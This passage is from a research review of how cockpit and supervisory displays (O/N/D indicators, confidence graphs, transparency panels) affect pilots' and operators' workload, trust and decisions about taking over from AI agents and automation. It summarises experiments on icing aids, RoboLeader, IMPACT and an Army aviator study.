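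An O/N/D indicator doesn't recommend an action, so it is less likely than a drawn route to steer a pilot towards one particular mistake. But it shares the advisory display's main weakness, because it shows a conclusion that a program reached from a limited set of facts. The dogfight formulas that compare two aircraft ignore any third one, so an O from such a formula means only that the AI has an advantage over the one opponent being compared. A busy pilot could easily take it to mean that the AI is safe.

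### New displays for pilots who command drones

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing for a fighter pilot who commands several drones. A planning system proposes what each drone should do, and the pilot monitors the plan, chooses between alternatives or changes them. The screen shows a large map with a summary of the plan beside it, and a panel for details.

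The summary combines several formats. At the top, a bar and a percentage show the expected success of the mission. Two more bars show how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how much risk it involves. Below them, icons stand for items such as timing, use of resources and danger to the drones. An icon is light grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Grey keeps the normal items inconspicuous, so a pilot can find a red one without checking each in turn. Selecting an icon opens its details.

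In the published example, the plan meets 60% of its objectives at a risk level of 80%, and its success rate is 40%. Ernst and colleagues say that the two lower measures add up to the success rate but give no formula. The figures would fit an average of 60% and 20%, where 20% is 100% minus the risk. If that is how the system works, "40%" is a score for the plan and doesn't mean that four in ten such missions would succeed. The bars could also confuse a pilot in a hurry, because a long success bar is good but a long risk bar is bad.

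Ernst and colleagues don't describe a trend mark, so a pilot who sees 40% can't tell whether the figure is falling or recovering. The system shows the new plans it proposes next to the current one, which helps the pilot compare options but doesn't show how the current plan has changed.

*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports a workshop in which German Air Force pilots assessed a mock-up display. The icons and bars made sense to them, but they found the breakdown of risk too detailed. They disliked a text-based schedule of the drones' tasks and wanted to see the tasks on a map. They also asked for more information on the main map and for drones that need as little supervision as possible. The researchers plan to revise the display and test it in a flight simulator.

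DLR tested the underlying approach in an earlier interface for supervising drones. *A Novel Human Machine Interface to Support Supervision and Guidance* (Friedrich and Lieb, 2019) reports that people found the interface easy to understand, and that increasing the number of drones had no significant effect on reactions, workload or situation awareness. This is encouraging, but the study compared numbers of drones, so it can't show that icons and bars work better than another format.

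Other recent designs are at a similar stage. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes showing controllers the agent's planned flight paths and giving its reasons only on request, but leaves tests with controllers to future work. In summer 2025, DLR (2025) tried out a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator. The display shows which cockpit tasks are due and whether the human or the computer should do them, but not how well the work is going.

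### What a designer can learn from a preference rating

Preference and performance do sometimes agree. Naval officers liked the TADMUS prototype, and it also improved their teams' performance. In experiments by Wickens and colleagues, the predictions that improved pilots' performance also made the work feel easier. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a display is good, and even weaker if the raters have seen only pictures of it or only situations that the computer handled well.

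Operators' ratings and comments are more reliable on matters they can observe for themselves, such as whether a symbol is confusing, a schedule takes too long to read or the map lacks something they need. Operators can also warn that they won't use a display. The German pilots' dislike of the text schedule is a good reason to redesign it, regardless of how they might perform with it in a simulator test.

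Operators can't report errors they didn't notice, so only a performance test can show whether a format helps them catch an AI's mistakes. For an O/N/D indicator, the test would show pilots the same assessments in three formats: a letter, a letter with an arrow, and a letter with a graph. It would measure how quickly they noticed a wrong assessment, whether they took over only when they were more likely than the AI to succeed, and how well they did their other work meanwhile.

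Researchers have to insert the wrong assessments deliberately. If an AI misjudges one fight in 20 and eight pilots each watch ten fights, only about four of the 80 fights will contain an error, too few to compare three formats. Researchers should also ask pilots twice which format they prefer, once after flying and again after seeing their own results. If the pilots' favourite changes, the first answer reflected convenience or mistakes they hadn't noticed.

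## Does showing an agent's confidence over time help operators rely on it at the right moments?

SoarTech's slides cite an experiment on aircraft icing in which some pilots saw a graph of a computer's confidence in its advice. The researchers recorded what the pilots did in a simulator, so the results are stronger evidence than the comments SoarTech collected. The experiment came out of a project to build an aid that would detect ice by its effect on how an aircraft flies.

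*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) explains why pilots need such an aid. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots can't always see the tail. Ice can make either the wing or the tail stall, causing a sudden loss of lift. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and raises it to recover from a tail stall, so acting on the wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse.

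### The harm from wrong information

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two versions of the aid with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display recommending a response, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

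Bragg and colleagues found that pilots without the aid stalled 30% of the time. Across both displays, pilots with the aid stalled 18% of the time when its information was correct and 89% when it was wrong. If the aid were correct on 70% of icy approaches, pilots using it would stall on about 39% of them, more often than pilots without it. At these rates, the aid would have to be correct about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often with it than without it.

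Wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who is told only where the aid has located the ice still has to work out a response, and may notice that the aircraft's behaviour doesn't fit. Bragg and colleagues see a use for commands in emergencies such as a stall, when acting at once may matter more than avoiding every wrong action. They prefer status displays when pilots have more time or a wrong action would have serious consequences.

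An O/N/D indicator is a status display, so a wrong indicator should do less harm than a wrong command. But pilots given wrong status information still did worse than pilots with no aid. Knowing that the aid was right 70% of the time didn't help them recognize when it was wrong.

### A fixed figure or a graph

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use a fallible aid better if they could see how its confidence changed over time. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Their aid used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing.

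In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), one group knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall, while the other saw a line graph of the aid's updated confidence for the current trial and the four before it.

Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. According to Price, pilots without the graph made about twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when they were busy.

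The reversals are the result most relevant to a pilot supervising an AI. Suppose an aid reports wing ice with low confidence, and the pilot lowers the nose. If the aircraft then handles worse, the low confidence gives the pilot a reason to doubt the diagnosis and try the opposite response. Taking over from an AI can similarly require a pilot to reverse an initial decision to trust it.

The experiment used experienced pilots and measured their actions, but it can't isolate the effect of showing the trend. Pilots with the graph saw both the aid's current confidence and its history, while the others saw neither. Seeing the current confidence alone might have produced the whole benefit. A third group that saw only the current confidence would have separated its effect from that of the history.

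The history also covered a different period than an O/N/D trend would. If the graph spanned five trials, as Price describes, a falling line meant that the aid's confidence had dropped from one approach to the next, not that a single approach was getting worse. A pilot watching a dogfight needs to know what has changed in the last few seconds.

The experiment also didn't settle whether the graph distracted pilots. An equipment failure occurred once in each session, and every pilot missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph hadn't increased the demands on pilots' attention. Price objects that the test can't show a difference between the groups if everyone missed the failure.

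### What "confidence" meant in the icing experiment

Price quotes McGuirl and Sarter's definition of system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". The word "accurate" means they were testing a reliable confidence figure. Pilots might have done worse with an agent like the household models tested by Yang and colleagues, which could be wrong even at 99% confidence.

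Cancro and colleagues describe the quantity more specifically, as a measure of how closely the current case matched the network's training data. The two descriptions are compatible if the network made more mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

On that description, low confidence reflected a weakness in the aid that the pilot didn't necessarily share. An unusual pattern of ice might cause the network to make errors without affecting the pilot's ability to feel the controls and respond, so low confidence was a good reason for pilots to rely more on themselves. A change from offensive to defensive in a dogfight is different, because a bad position reduces the chance of winning no matter who is flying.

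The icing project planned separate cockpit displays for these two kinds of information, one showing how the icing was developing and the other showing the system's continuously updated reliability. The O/N/D trend resembles the icing display, but McGuirl and Sarter tested a version of the reliability display. Their result therefore supports showing the AI's confidence in its "O" more than it supports adding a trend arrow.

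### Experiments with less encouraging results

Price tested confidence displays on an everyday decision, choosing a prescription drug plan. A computer recommended a plan and showed its confidence in one of several formats, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours and faces. The format had no effect on trust, and people who saw no confidence information performed about as well as those who did.

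Price suspects that participants judged the computer by how often it was right. They could learn this without the confidence display because they saw feedback after every decision. Choosing a drug plan is very different from flying a damaged aircraft, but the result is a reason not to assume that a confidence display will help with every task.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), people responded strongly to displayed confidence but didn't use it well. Forty-one students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then showed its confidence that a target was present (75%, 50% or 25%) as a number and a coloured bar. The figures were accurate, so 75% of the images marked "75%" contained a target.

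The table gives the results for clear images. A false alarm means answering "target" when no target was present. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Displayed confidence | Share of answers that were "target" | False alarms among images without a target | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | About 70% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | About 62% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | About 70% |

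Someone who ignored the images and always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right 75% of the time at both levels. The students, who also had the images, were right only about 70% of the time. They seem to have matched how often they answered "target" to the displayed percentage, when they should have chosen the more likely answer unless the image gave them a strong reason not to.

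Spain and Bliss treat the rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence. Some of the rise was reasonable, because an observer who knows that a target is likely should need less evidence to report one. The extra false alarms matter little if the next step is to look again, but a great deal if it is to fire on an aircraft.

The aid's reputation also affected how people used the number. The comparison was split evenly between an aid described as an "expert" with advanced algorithms and one described as "obsolete", but the two differed only in description. With blurred images and a displayed confidence of 50%, students answered "target" about 16 times out of 24 with the "expert" aid and 13 times with the "obsolete" one. Pilots who have heard that an AI is exceptionally good may likewise give its "75" more weight than is justified.

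A confidence display can also have too little effect. In Okamura and Yamada's pothole experiment, bad weather made the drone less reliable than the people supervising it. A continuous indicator showed the drop in reliability, and the picture and sound made the weather obvious, but people who had only this indicator didn't switch to manual inspection significantly more often.

One possible explanation is that they had to compare the drone's reliability with their own to see that they should take over, and the indicator showed only the drone's. The instructor pilots in the icing experiment had an easier test, because they could feel whether the aircraft was responding to their first action.

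The benefit of a displayed probability also depends on the quality of the forecast behind it. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020) examined decisions about hazardous weather along a flight path. People's forecasts had a Brier score 41% better with the most accurate version of the tool than without it, but only 7% better with a version closer to present weather forecasting. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the tool's, so they didn't get the full benefit of its accuracy. The participants weren't pilots, and the study recommends repeating the work with pilots before introducing such tools in cockpits.

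*Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (2022) reviews earlier studies with more favourable results. In one, people performed a memory task better when a memory aid showed how uncertain it was. In another, people relied more on a mobile device when they saw its reliability, which is an improvement only if the device was reliable enough to justify the extra reliance.

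### Evidence from cars

Like the pilot, a driver supervising a partly automated car may have to take control at short notice. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) put drivers in a simulator where the automation sometimes stopped unexpectedly. Some drivers had a basic visual display, while others had an interface that used several senses to indicate the automation's limits.

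The richer interface improved drivers' attention and their awareness of whether the automation was on, but the benefits depended on the situation. It also increased trust. The two interfaces differed in both what they conveyed and which senses they used, so the comparison can't show that information about reliability caused the improvement.

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023), an in-car agent asked drivers to take over and gave information that was either always accurate or accurate 67% of the time. Drivers complied less often with the less accurate agent when they had to ask for the information, but the researchers found no such difference when the agent volunteered what was happening and why.

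A ready-made explanation may have made drivers less alert to how reliable the agent was, although the lack of a detectable difference doesn't prove this. Drivers' reported trust didn't change either way, so a questionnaire would not have detected the effect on compliance. An important difference is that these drivers responded to a request, whereas a pilot watching an O/N/D indicator has to decide without one.

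Questionnaires about uncertainty can mislead too. *Dissociating certainty and uncertainty for passengers of autonomous vehicles* (2026) found that passengers don't experience certainty and uncertainty as exact opposites. A display that reduces uncertainty may not increase certainty by the same amount, so researchers should ask about each separately.

### Why a bad assessment isn't enough reason to take over

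In the icing and radar experiments, people judged whether a computer's advice was right. A pilot supervising a dogfight instead has to decide whether to fly or let the AI fly, by comparing the AI's chance of winning with their own.

A defensive AI with a 30% chance should keep flying if the pilot would have only a 20% chance. A pilot can also have good reason to take over from an AI that isn't in trouble. If the indicator shows N and the AI has a 60% chance, taking over is better if the pilot would have a 65% chance, even though nothing on the display looks alarming.

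A trend has the same limitation. In the two invented fights below, the AI's chance of winning falls by the same amount over ten seconds, but only one fall is a reason for the operator to take over.

| | Fight A: the opponent gets into a better position | Fight B: the AI's sensor fails, but the pilot can see the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | Falls from 70% to 40% | Falls from 70% to 40% |
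| Pilot's chance of winning | Falls from 60% to 30% | Stays at 60% |
| Pilot's advantage over the AI | Stays at −10 points | Rises from −10 to +20 points |
| Better choice after ten seconds | Leave the AI flying | Take over |

A downward arrow based on the AI's chance of winning would look the same in both fights. An O/N/D indicator could be even more misleading. In fight A, it would drop towards D, tempting the pilot to take over when the AI is still the better choice. In fight B, it might stay at O if the AI hadn't detected its sensor fault.

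### How people make the comparison without help

In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) model the comparison as a product of memory. They used data from a task in which people searched aerial images for a target and could get help from either an automated assistant, which answered immediately but was right 70% of the time, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds.

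In the model, a person remembers each past experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. When a new case arises, the person recalls similar experiences and forms an expectation about each option. If the automation has the best expected outcome, the person relies on it. Memories that are recent or often repeated count for more, because each has an activation of

A = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d)) + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the person had or recalled the experience for the jth time, and d sets how quickly memories fade. With d at 0.5, an experience from one minute ago contributes ten times as much to the sum as one from 100 minutes ago. The model reproduced people's choices well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to their ratings.

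If pilots work this way, supervising an AI could gradually distort their judgement. A pilot who has watched an AI win several fights this week, but last fought by hand months ago, has fresher memories of the AI's ability than of their own. Displaying the AI's confidence would update the pilot's estimate of the AI's ability but not of their own.

People can misjudge their own ability even when they have just practised. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 and their trust in an automated system at 3.35, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the system scored 2.6 on d′, a measure of how well a person or system tells two kinds of case apart, while the participants scored 1.79. With equal numbers of each kind and no bias towards either answer, those scores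 correspond to about 90% and 81% correct. Participants used the system less than they should have.

When another system was less accurate, participants still relied on it to some extent, even though they trusted it less than themselves. Correcting both estimates would therefore remove only one source of bad decisions.

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), experienced operators searched for undersea threats with an automatic system that pointed out possible targets. As they tired, they still detected threats about as well, but they became worse at judging their own accuracy and trusted the system less. The paper suggests adding the system's confidence to its cues but doesn't test this. Even if it helped, a tired operator might still misjudge their own chance of being right.

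### What a trend display would have to add

The most useful addition to the display would be the cause of a decline. A designer could keep the O/N/D trend for the position and add a separate mark for problems specific to the AI, such as a lost sensor or an opponent unlike any in its training. The pilot would see a falling trend without the mark in fight A, but would see the mark in fight B even if the letter stayed the same. The mark would take up little room on a helmet display. The icing experiment offers some support for this design, because its confidence graph also concerned the aid's own limits.

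The display's estimate of the pilot's chance of winning would also have to account for the seconds the pilot spends looking up, finding the opponent and taking the controls. For example, a pilot who would have a 65% chance if already flying might have only a 57% chance after the handover. If the AI's chance is 60%, the pilot should leave it in control.

A trend could help with this timing if it tracked the difference between the AI and the pilot. Suppose the AI's chance is 30 points higher than the pilot's, but its lead is shrinking by four points a second. The two will be level in 7.5 seconds. If a handover takes five seconds, the pilot should begin it in 2.5 seconds, while the AI is still ahead. A pilot who waited until the two were level would take control five seconds too late. This assumes the lead keeps shrinking at the same rate, which it may not do in a dogfight.

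Estimating the pilot's chance of winning is the hardest part. Researchers would need almost 1,500 fights by the pilot and as many by the AI to distinguish a 65% win rate from a 60% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI can fight that often in simulation, but a pilot can't. Distinguishing 60% from 30% takes only about 40 fights each. A display could therefore justify a takeover when the difference is large. A five-point advantage will usually be too small to establish, but a wrong choice also does the least harm when the difference is small.

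Records from many pilots could supply a rough starting figure if they covered similar positions and included the handover. The figure would still be an average, so it could be badly wrong for a pilot who is exhausted or unusually skilled. Showing it as a broad range would be more honest than showing a precise percentage beside the AI's.

To test whether such a display improves how operators compare the agent with themselves, researchers have to measure both sides of the comparison. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) measures relative trust in a face-matching task. Participants rate their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10, and the researchers subtract the second rating from the first. A pilot who rates the AI 7 and themselves 8 would have a relative trust of −1. Both ratings are subjective, so researchers would also need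 to know how well the pilot and the AI performed to tell whether −1 was justified.

Confidence displays for fighter aircraft remain a proposal. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) predicts that explanations showing an agent's uncertainty will improve calibrated reliance. It recommends experiments that measure when pilots intervene, how well they recover after the system makes an error, and whether their trust is calibrated. If these experiments also measured the pilot's own chance of success, researchers could distinguish a good takeover from one that merely followed a bad reading.

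## What do these displays do to workload, awareness and trust?

Besides confidence figures, researchers have tested displays of what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, which are the three levels of the SAT model. Nearly all of these displays show much more than an O/N/D indicator, but studies of them are still the best evidence on how much effort it takes operators to use such information, and on whether it improves their decisions about when to rely on the agent.

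### Rejecting a bad plan

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the most favourable results. In this first IMPACT experiment, participants chose between an agent's recommended plan for uncrewed vehicles and an alternative. They also received intelligence messages, only some of which mattered to the task.

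The display had three versions. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, using faded graphics and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the results. The table's first row is calculated from the reported improvements. The last column assumes that the recommended plan was the better one in five of every eight trials, as Cha and colleagues report for this project.

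| Display | Accepted a good plan | Rejected a bad plan | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% | About 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | About 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | About 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Reasons helped with both good and bad plans, while the uncertainty marks helped almost entirely with bad ones, where they added 14 percentage points. Cha and colleagues say the marks brought no improvement in this experiment, but that is true only of the good plans.

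Rejecting bad advice is the part of the task most like taking over from an AI. A note about fog probably helped because it gave people something specific to check against the latest messages. With only a percentage, they would have known to be careful but not what to check.

Decision times and self-rated workload were about the same with all three displays. People trusted the agent's decisions more with the most detailed display than with the least detailed one, and in this case the higher trust accompanied better decisions.

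In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) also used a base-defence task in which an agent managed a team of vehicles. According to Bhaskara's summary of early results that Stowers and colleagues published in 2016, people accepted good plans most often when the display included uncertainty, but they rated that display the least usable. The early report omitted the statistics, so both differences could be due to chance.

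### What people knew about a robot they were watching

In the Autonomous Squad Member experiments, people watched the infantry robot but couldn't correct it. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave 45 students one of three displays, which showed status alone, status with reasoning, or status with reasoning, projections and uncertainty.

Trust rose during the experiment only among participants who saw status and reasoning. The study found no measurable differences in awareness or workload, but this is weak evidence that the displays had no effect on them. With an average of 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation.

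Selkowitz and colleagues' follow-up, which used redesigned icons, found that people had better situation awareness when the display included projections. Bhaskara breaks this result down by type of question. People answered questions about the robot's current status equally well with every display, but with projections they were better at explaining its reasoning and stating what it predicted would happen.

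Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the display with projections contained the answers to questions about projections. Knowing a robot's forecast is also different from knowing what will happen. If the forecast had been wrong, a participant could have repeated it and still received full marks. Similarly, a pilot who can report that the AI classes its own position as offensive knows the AI's assessment, but may have missed a second opponent that the AI also failed to detect.

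In these studies, people also had to look for targets around the robot. The reviews found little sign that richer displays affected how well they did this. But in one study of the same robot, eye tracking showed that people's gaze rested longer on the display when it contained more symbols. A display can take up more viewing time without raising self-rated workload, and the viewing time may matter more for a pilot planning a drone attack. If a pilot checks a display every ten seconds, half-second looks take 5% of the pilot's time and two-second looks take 20%.

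### When one more fact made people less careful

In Julia Wright's experiments with an agent called RoboLeader, more explanation was not always better. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), 60 people each supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages from their commander. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions. Six were wrong because the commander had sent the participants information that the agent didn't have.

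Twenty people received only the recommendation. Another 20 also received a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the remaining 20 received the reason and the age of the report it came from.

| Message | Bad advice accepted, out of 6 | Good advice rejected, out of 12 | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| With a reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

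Showing a reason with the advice cut acceptance of bad advice from 54% to 19%, but adding the report's age raised it to 44%. Six of the 20 people who saw no reasons accepted every bad suggestion. The groups rejected good advice about equally often, so seeing a reason had not made people more suspicious of advice in general. Overall scores were closer together, at 14.1 out of 18 with no reason, 15.7 with a reason, and 14.7 with a reason and the report's age. These differences weren't statistically significant.

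Wright chose age because operators might not know how to use it in a decision, even though a six-hour-old report of fog deserves less weight than a fresh one. The result is therefore evidence about ambiguous information more than about large amounts of it. Age adds only one line of text, but people who can't work out what it implies may default to the agent's advice.

A designer who relied on the trust ratings would have chosen the wrong message. The group that made the best decisions about bad advice gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating, significantly below that of the group that also saw the report's age. Lower trust was appropriate because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

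In a second experiment, people could see information about both the current route and the suggested one. They rejected RoboLeader's advice more often, whatever information came with it, and its reasons had little effect on how readily they accepted bad suggestions. Adding ambiguous information was again associated with worse performance and shorter decision times. An explanation seems to matter most when operators can't see the situation for themselves. If so, a pilot fighting beyond visual range would gain more from an AI's reasons than one in a dogfight.

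Projections can also worsen performance. Bhaskara describes an earlier study by Wright and colleagues in which people chose routes for soldiers accompanied by a robot. In one experiment, people who saw reasons along with the routes used less fuel than people who saw only the routes. People who also saw projections of how each choice would affect the whole mission used more fuel than those who saw just the routes and reasons.

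### Seventeen experiments together

Bhaskara concludes from five studies that showing an agent's reasons tended to improve performance, while adding further information sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Workload didn't change in the three studies that measured it, and response time increased in only one experiment. The results for trust and usability were inconsistent, partly because "high transparency" meant showing projections in one study, uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third.

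*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a larger review that covers 17 experiments, including some of the same ones. People responded to an agent's proposals in six experiments, supervised an agent and acted when necessary in five, and only watched in the other six. The review found a promising pattern of better awareness and performance without added workload when people responded to proposals or supervised. A pilot who can take over from an AI counts as a supervisor, but a pilot absorbed in another task may spend most of a fight neither supervising nor responding to proposals.

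Only two of the experiments found higher workload. In the squad robot experiment, the increase appeared in the eye-tracking data. In the other, it came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to extra reading. Several studies found lower workload. In one, participants watched an automated wingman deal with missile threats, and their workload fell when it communicated how it would support them and correct their errors. This study is the closest of the 17 to air combat, but its participants could not take back control.

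The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, displays showed, next to each component, what the automation was doing to it. Operators reported less workload and responded faster when something went wrong. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant, and separate displays described its activities. Workload stayed the same, but operators detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant and checked its information less.

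The difference may be due to where the information appears, because operators have to look away from the plant to read a separate screen. The experiments can't establish this, because the kind of automation also changed. They still give a reason to put an O/N/D indicator near the flight symbols a pilot already reads, as SoarTech did.

Van de Merwe and colleagues point out two weaknesses across the 17 studies. Twelve used people without expertise in the job, usually students, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Every study also added information cumulatively, so displays with projections also showed the reasons and current state. The effect of projections without the reasons is therefore unknown.

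### The Army's experiment with aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) does not have the first weakness. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory recruited 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each completed four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulation of cockpit work. They had to do four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, set radio frequencies, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balance fuel between tanks.

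Automation could take over any of these tasks. Its target score was 85% on the joystick task and 80% on the others, about as good as a novice or slightly better, so handing over everything wasn't always the best choice. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. The system tried to take over a task when the estimate rose above an upper limit and to give one back when it fell below a lower limit.

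The researchers varied two features of this arrangement:

- **Transparency.** In transparent sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's settings. In opaque sessions there was no panel, and the aviator saw only a set of switches for the automation.
- **Handover.** In voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In forced sessions, the system made the change itself and the aviator couldn't reverse it.

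Every aviator worked under all four combinations. The researchers combined ten measures of workload, including self-ratings, pupil size, heart rhythm and task scores, into one statistical analysis. They did the same for awareness and for trust.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload (p = .002) and that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005 for awareness overall). They had predicted that transparency would lower workload and improve awareness and trust. Transparency had no reliable effect on trust (p = .098). The type of handover affected trust (p = .002) and, more strongly, awareness (p < .001), and both were better with voluntary handovers. Voluntary handover didn't reliably change workload (p = .205).

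The report recommends opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default for demanding flight. It recommends limiting transparent displays to training, rehearsal, quieter phases or use on request, and forced handovers to emergencies.

### Averages that contradict the conclusions

The averages in the same report don't fit its conclusions about transparency. The table below shows some of these averages, with task scores reversed so that higher means better performance.

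| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

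The conclusion that the panel raised workload is based mainly on multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, the only two individual workload measures that differed significantly between the displays. But the averages on both were better with the panel, and self-rated workload was practically the same with and without it. Projection was also much better with the panel. Comprehension was better without it, and aviators without it looked back at the joystick and fuel tasks more often, which the report counts as a sign of better awareness.

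Either the averages or the written conclusions must contain an error, and the averages seem more likely to be right. Read the same way, they show better radio scores with voluntary handover, which agrees with the report's text. The report's closing pages also credit transparency with "supporting projection", which fits the averages and contradicts the summary. The error may come from the method used to combine the measures, which doesn't by itself determine whether a high combined score means high or low workload.

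If the averages are right, the panel helped aviators manage their tasks and look ahead without changing how hard they felt they were working, but it also made them somewhat worse at comprehension and less likely to look back at two of the tasks. Those results would remove the workload argument for making displays opaque by default and leave the evidence on awareness mixed. The experiment is poor evidence for or against transparency until Vogl and colleagues correct or explain the figures.

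The results for handover don't have this problem, but they cover less than the words "trust" and "comprehension" suggest. One comprehension question was about which tasks were automated in the previous round. People who had flipped the switches themselves would naturally remember this better than people whose tasks had changed without their consent.

Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between voluntary and forced handover. The evidence for an effect on trust came mostly from eye tracking, and rests on the assumption that people look less at an automated task if they trust the automation. The clearest single difference was in the fuel task. With forced handover, the measure of how much aviators watched the task while it was automated averaged 18% without the panel and 33% with it. With voluntary handover, it averaged 12% without the panel and 14% with it.

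The result suggests that people monitor automation less when they have agreed to it, though aviators who could choose may have handed over the tasks they least needed to watch. Monitoring less frees attention for other work, but it is dangerous if the automation isn't good enough. It also isn't always a sign of well-calibrated trust, and some checking was sensible here because the automation was designed to make mistakes.

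### Why the experiments disagree

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the simplest explanation for the mixed results, which is that some displays showed too much. In the study, 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, considering travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect the vehicle.

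One group of students saw only the basic map and figures. A second group also saw bar graphs of the system's final score for each vehicle on each factor. A third group saw the same graphs, plus symbols and numbers showing how the system had calculated the scores.

| Display | Time for a correct decision | Self-rated workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Map and figures | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| With final scores | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
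| With scores and calculations | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

The fullest display was faster to use and less demanding than the middle one. Students who saw only a final score had to redo the calculation to check it, while those who saw the calculation could spot a missing or wrong number. The amount of information on a screen therefore does not reliably predict the effort of using it, and an unexplained score may take more effort than one shown with its reasons if the operator tries to verify it.

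How busy people were also matters. In the RoboLeader experiments, the simulation paused while people considered a recommendation, so reading a reason couldn't make them miss a threat. Bhaskara notes that researchers had yet to test whether time pressure would weaken the benefits of transparency. The Army's aviators had to keep up four tasks while looking at the panel, so their experiment is a good test in principle. The published averages of their task scores rose with the panel, which suggests that competition for attention isn't the whole explanation.

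A better explanation for several of the results is how relevant the displayed information was to the operator's decision. Mercado and colleagues displayed reasons that helped people judge whether a plan was good. The Army's panel displayed the aviator's estimated workload, which explains why the system would take over a task but not how well it would perform it. In the forced sessions, aviators had no handover decision to make, so the panel could do little except satisfy their curiosity or help them anticipate a change.

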